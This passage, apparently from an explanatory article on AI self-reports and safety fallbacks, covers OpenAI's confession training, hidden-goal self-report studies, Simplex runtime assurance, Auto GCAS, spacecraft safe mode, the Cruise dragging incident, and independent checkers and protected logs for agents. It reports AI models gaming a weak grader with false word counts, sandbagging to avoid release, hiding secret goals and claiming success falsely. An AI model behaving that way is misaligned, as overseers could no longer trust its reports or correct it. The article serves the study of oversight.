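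5. That score affects only the training of the confession. Admitting a shortcut cannot lower the reward for the answer, and denying one cannot raise it.

In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so a model that never broke its instructions would score zero without ever confessing. The share of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess would be about 9 per cent if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 22 per cent if it misbehaved in a fifth.

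The tests covered scheming, exploiting a grader, ignoring instructions and making up facts. The training improved confessions in most tests, but seemed to make them worse in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. In that test, the model's instructions said that a high score would prevent its release. The model usually admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but in many borderline cases it did not say that it had done so to avoid a high score. Confessions may therefore be better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it.

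#### A grader that could not count

The most informative test used a deliberately weak grader. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted these false counts. An equally weak grader scored the model's confessions, so the model could have learned to lie there too, but it confessed more and more often until it admitted nearly every violation.

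OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. Suppose the grader accepts a faked answer 60 per cent of the time, and an honest attempt at the task succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, so faking earns more. In the confession, the grader might also accept a false denial 60 per cent of the time, but it might accept an admission that points to a sentence with nine words 95 per cent of the time, so the best strategy is to cheat and then confess.

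This is good evidence that confessions can stay honest while answers get worse, at least when the cheating is crude and easy to demonstrate. It does not show how much the confession training contributed, because the researchers did not run the same experiment without it. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked, and the researchers found no case, before or after the training, in which it deliberately left out something it knew. So the training may have made its confessions more thorough rather than more honest. To test whether the training can make a model more honest, researchers would have to start with one that lies in its confessions.

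### When the report is "nothing wrong"

The main objection to confessions is that they are hard to verify when a model reports no serious error. When a model admits an error, the grader can check that specific error. But verifying a report that nothing is wrong, or that the worst problem was a clumsy sentence, is as hard as checking the original work in full, and a grader that could do that would not need the confession.

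The reward can even favour hiding a shortcut. Suppose the grader would notice a subtle shortcut only 1 per cent of the time, but would misunderstand a true confession and mark it as inaccurate 5 per cent of the time. A report that doesn't mention the shortcut would then earn the reward 99 per cent of the time and a true confession 95 per cent, so training would teach the model not to confess.

OpenAI's researchers have replied that a model can rarely predict exactly what a grader will catch, so admitting a fault is the safer choice. They are also trying to give the grader more computing time than the model had, and to penalise omissions heavily. In the example, a penalty of more than four times the reward would make confession the better strategy. But if the grader caught only one such shortcut in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 500 times the reward, and a penalty that large might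 lead a model to confess to things it had not done.

The reply is convincing for blatant shortcuts, which are most of what today's tests contain. For subtle ones, it requires a grader that can sometimes find them without help, and there is little evidence yet that graders can. Trainers could plant shortcuts they already know about and reward the model for reporting them. It is unclear whether a model that learns to confess to planted shortcuts will also confess to ones nobody planted, especially if it can tell which tasks are tests.

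### Self-report fine-tuning

Honesty about small things seems to carry over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 short examples. In each example, the model answered a school-level question, and the user then asked whether the answer was true. Half of the answers were correct and half were false, but the model always replied honestly to the follow-up question.

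The researchers tested the original GPT-4.1 and the trained version on four long tasks in which the instructions gave the model a secret goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. In one task, the model had to book only American Airlines flights for a group of visitors, although they were far more expensive. The researchers then asked the model to choose between two statements, that it had hidden goals or that it had none. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having any. The trained version's answers had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, and it falsely admitted to hidden goals in at most 1 per cent of the runs that had no secret goal. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the goal's details, depending on the task.

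The training did not stop the model from pursuing the secret goals. The model also confessed to having a goal whether or not it had achieved it, so it was reporting its instructions rather than its actions. Because those instructions demanded secrecy, the model might have become more open partly because it had become less obedient. In a separate test, it followed its system instructions over a conflicting user request in 61 per cent of cases, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience is the main cause of the openness, but they recommend future tests in which the model can be honest without breaking an instruction.

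A model can easily find a secret goal written into its instructions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studies a harder case, in which models picked up bad habits from narrow training examples. After self-report training, some could describe a habit in general terms, such as giving false information, instead of only repeating particular examples. Without that training, none reported correctly. But this openness may not last. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that in a controlled setting, models' disclosure of failures was unstable under reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers use for agents. A developer would have to retest a model's honesty after each round of reinforcement learning.

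### Errors that the model does not recognise

None of these methods gives a model information it lacks. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model that misreads a request will do the wrong task, check the result against its misreading and honestly report that it complied. The confession then repeats the error, much as an agent's own tests can pass when they rest on the same misunderstanding as its code.

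Training a model to admit the errors marked by an answer key may weaken its honesty about secret goals. Li and colleagues tested something close to this on hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, so it evidently believed that answer. When they trained the model to follow the key and call its answer false, most of its honesty about secret goals disappeared. When they instead trained it to follow its own belief and vouch for the answer, much of that honesty came back.

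The likely reason is that a model trained to call an answer false when it believes the answer is true learns to say things it does not believe. Honesty training therefore has to be limited to errors the model can recognise. Finding the remaining errors takes outside evidence, such as a test the model did not write or a reading from an instrument it does not control.

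## Independent supervisors and safe fallback

Outside evidence can arrive too late to help. When a lander's rangefinder reading differs from its predicted altitude, its software has only seconds to decide whether to use the reading, and may be unable to determine which is wrong. The software can still choose sensibly by comparing the consequences of using a wrong reading with those of ignoring a correct one.

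### A rule for doubtful readings

If p is the chance that a reading is false, the software should reject the reading when:

p × cost of using a false reading > (1 − p) × cost of discarding a true one

Suppose a reading is 3 km higher than predicted and has a 30 per cent chance of being false. The costs below are on a scale where losing the craft counts as 100:

| Phase | Cost of using a false reading | Cost of discarding a true one | Expected cost of using it | Expected cost of discarding it |
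|---|---|---|---|---|
| High above the surface | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Final descent | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

High up, using a false reading would waste propellant, while discarding a true one does little harm because the lander has time to take more. The software should therefore discard the reading. Near the ground, either mistake destroys the craft, so the software should go with the more likely explanation and use the reading. Solving the rule for p shows that the lander should reject readings with more than a 9 per cent chance of being false when it is high up and more than a 50 per cent chance when it is near the ground, so no single fixed limit suits both phases.

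The harm from discarding a reading also depends on how long the decision lasts. Discarding one reading does little harm if the next can reverse the decision, but Hakuto-R's software stopped using its rangefinder for the rest of the flight.

Sometimes the system has a third option. Suppose the lander can hover for ten seconds while another instrument takes a measurement, with a loss of 20 in propellant and risk whichever explanation is right. In the final descent, hovering is then better than using the reading (30) or discarding it (70), and it remains the best choice as long as p is between 20 and 80 per cent. A good fallback is acceptable under every explanation the system has not ruled out.

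### The Simplex design

A fallback also has to work when the main controller is the faulty part. The Simplex design deals with this by combining a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers trust, and a switch between them. The switch repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts the state the machine would be in if it carried out that command for one cycle.
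3. The switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The third step depends on a distinction that Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but no controller can save it. The switch therefore needs a smaller set, S, of allowed states from which the simple controller can keep the machine inside S from then on:

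if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance, v² / 2b, is 1 m. The complex controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The robot would then be about 0.21 m closer to the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s, and would need about 1.10 m to stop. The switch should therefore allow the command only if the wall is at least 1.31 m away. At 1.2 m the robot could still stop now, but not after accelerating for another 0.1 seconds, so the switch applies the brakes.

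The main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the switch and the simple controller. They can replace the neural network with a larger one without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller. A robot whose network kept steering it toward walls would be safe, but it would brake too often to do much else.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks while the system runs instead of proving the backup controller safe in advance. This allows the backup to be a neural network too. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

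### What has to be independent

Any such proof assumes that the switch receives correct information. Suppose the robot's rangefinder reads 0.4 m too far. When the wall is really 0.95 m away, the switch reads 1.35 m and allows the acceleration. It brakes one cycle later, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. Nothing in the rangefinder's readings would make a complex controller that uses them slow down earlier.

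| What the controller and switch share | How both can fail | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A knocked rangefinder makes the wall look farther away | A second sensor of another kind on its own mount |
| Power | A voltage drop stops the controller and the switch | A separate supply, and brakes that engage when power fails |
| Code | A bug in a shared library gives both the wrong speed | Separately written code for the switch |
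| Assumptions | Both rely on braking figures for a dry floor | Braking limits measured on the worst floor the robot will meet |

Copies of the complex controller would not be independent of it, because they would share its design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such faults as common in components that learn.

Assumptions are the hardest to separate, because the designers of the controller and the switch may share a false belief. Bulusu gives the example of a controller that is provably stable at its assumed sampling rate but loses that guarantee when another task on the same computer overruns and delays it too long. A switch that relies on the same timing would brake too late.

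Engineers can allow for some errors by adding a margin. If the rangefinder might read 0.4 m too far and a wet floor might halve the braking, the robot needs a reading of 2.81 m instead of 1.31 m before it may accelerate. With this margin, it will stop unnecessarily more often. The simple controller can also fail when the system switches to it, especially if nobody has tested it for months.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

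The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. A human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

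Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 and 13. AFRL also states that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies into the ground with the aircraft under control, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. By that estimate, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The counts of saved pilots are stronger evidence than the estimate, although they leave out any times when the system pulled up needlessly or too late.

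Needless recoveries matter because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which flies most of the Air Force's fighters, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when needed, so Auto GCAS waits until the last instant to act. According to AFRL, it relies on satellite navigation and a digital map of the terrain. Both work whether or not the pilot is conscious, so the system is independent of the failure it most needs to catch, a pilot losing consciousness, though errors in the map can still affect it.

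### Safe mode

Most spacecraft have a fallback called safe mode. The craft switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. This suits almost any fault, because a craft that has power and a radio link can usually wait safely while engineers look for the cause.

NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, because of a timing flaw in a sequence of commands. Engineers had it working normally again by 7 July and lost few observations. For the flyby itself, they set the software to deal with any fault and carry on with the timetable instead of entering safe mode, because the craft could not stop and would pass Pluto only once. A probe that has to fire its engine to enter orbit faces the same problem, since waiting for instructions could mean flying past the planet.

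Safe mode can also depend on the part that has failed. In June 1998 the solar observatory SOHO went into its emergency mode. A joint NASA and ESA investigation found that the software was relying on a gyroscope that an earlier command sequence had left switched off. The software fired thrusters to correct a rotation that did not exist, which made the craft spin. Controllers on the ground saw that two gyroscopes disagreed, decided that the working one was faulty and switched it off. They then lost contact with SOHO for more than five weeks.

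### Minimal-risk manoeuvres

A driverless car's equivalent of safe mode is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this is only a stable, stopped condition that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

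Stopping in the lane may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the car has to move first, and it needs to know what is around it and underneath it. The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, therefore matched the manoeuvre to how well the car could still drive:

| Degraded state | Condition | What the car does |
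|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Finishes the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
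| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This scale covers faults in the car. After a collision, separate rules chose between pulling over and an emergency stop, based partly on what the car had hit and which part of the car took the impact.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. Cruise (2024) later published a report on the collision by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis gives this sequence:

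| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts to her body resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded state because its wheels have turned by different amounts |
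| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software worked out where an impact was from the position of the tracked object just before contact. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's bodywork hid all but a raised leg from its lidar. The software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact called for the car to pull over into the outermost lane.

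The car was already in that lane but moved anyway because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. Exponent names the side-impact error as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but it did not have time to evaluate every aspect of the driving software. A left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

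The car stopped because its self-diagnosis was wrong. According to a passage of the law firm's report quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the left rear wheel was on the pedestrian's leg and turning at a different speed from the others. The diagnostic software attributed the difference to a failed wheel speed sensor. The sensor was working, but the programmed response to a failed sensor was to stop, which happened to be right for a trapped person too. Without the misdiagnosis, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while it looked for a place to stop. A more fault-tolerant design that ignored the suspect sensor and relied on the other three might also have kept driving.

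The wheel check was not a substitute for a check under the car. It took about four seconds after the car started moving, and Koopman notes that the car then slowed gradually, although the official account calls this an immediate stop.

By the decision rule, staying put was the better default. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a person is under the car after it hits something that is not a vehicle, and driving off would then do 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly blocking a lane for a few minutes, the expected harm is 10 for moving and 0.99 for staying. The real chance must have been far higher, since the car had been tracking a pedestrian until shortly before the impact. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an instruction from a remote operator. The operators connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

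Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but says an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman instead stresses Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided the first impact by braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane. Cruise recalled 950 of its automated driving systems. The recall notice published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should stay where it is.

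Cruise also left the second movement out of its own account of the collision. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after company leaders learned otherwise, and the company's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. A 45-second recording from the car's cameras showed what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because of the omission.

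### Outside checks on software agents

A software agent's reports on its own work need the same kind of separate evidence. The Simplex design applies fairly directly, with the language model as the complex controller and ordinary software as the switch.

The switch can again check whether the next state is recoverable. If an agent wants to rewrite a database, the software can first save a copy and check that it can restore it. A payment or an email is harder to take back, so the software can hold it until a person approves. Stopping an agent can also do harm, for example when it has moved half the records to a new system and customers are using both systems. A safe fallback would then halt the agent and restore the saved copy.

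#### Checking the end state

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei et al., 2026) points out that an agent can complete a task without succeeding at it. A coding agent can finish a build that still contains bugs, and an agent investigating a breakdown can stop too early even though nothing abnormal appears during the run. Software that only checks the log for errors would miss both failures.

A separate check should therefore examine the result. For the hotel booking, it would read the special requests field after the agent has finished. For a program, it would run tests that the agent has not seen and cannot change. If the checker is another language model, it should receive the user's original request and the final state but not the agent's account, because a confident account can sway it. Even then, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

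Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this could help a good deal, although each measures only one part of the design. In *RUIBench*, for example, the fresh model recognised the failures behind at least 70 per cent of each agent's false claims. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but reports success on 80, so 20 of its reports are false. A checker that catches 70 per cent of the false reports and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones would accept 63 reports, of which six would be false. False reports would fall from 25 per cent to about 10 per cent of the success reports the user receives. Advani's results on telecom tasks, where the customer could check the outcome, also suggest a benefit.

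#### "Could not verify"

A checker that can answer only "done" or "not done" has to guess when evidence is missing. A third answer, "could not verify", serves the same purpose as hovering in the lander example. Suppose the loss is 100 for accepting a false report, 10 for rejecting a true one, because someone repeats the work, and 5 for asking a person to look. The checker should accept a report if the chance that it is false is below 5 per cent, reject it if the chance is above 50 per cent, and ask a person in between.

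The agent, like the checker, needs to be able to answer "could not verify". In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, a named failure state served this purpose and made invented answers much rarer. An agent or checker might use this answer to avoid difficult work. Operators can test for this by including tasks whose results they already know and counting how often it answers "could not verify" when the evidence was available.

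#### Logs that the agent does not write

Checks also need a record that the agent cannot edit. The software that runs the tools can write each call and result to storage that the agent has no permission to change. Neither the agent's summary nor a log file in a folder where the agent can delete files is an adequate substitute. Bulusu lists poor records for investigating failures as one of four structural gaps in computer-controlled machines, because operators who cannot find out why a system failed cannot prevent a repeat.

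A protected log can still be incomplete. If an agent starts a script on another server, the log may contain the command and the reply "started", but nothing about what the script did next. The operator then needs to get a log from that server or check the files the script was supposed to change.
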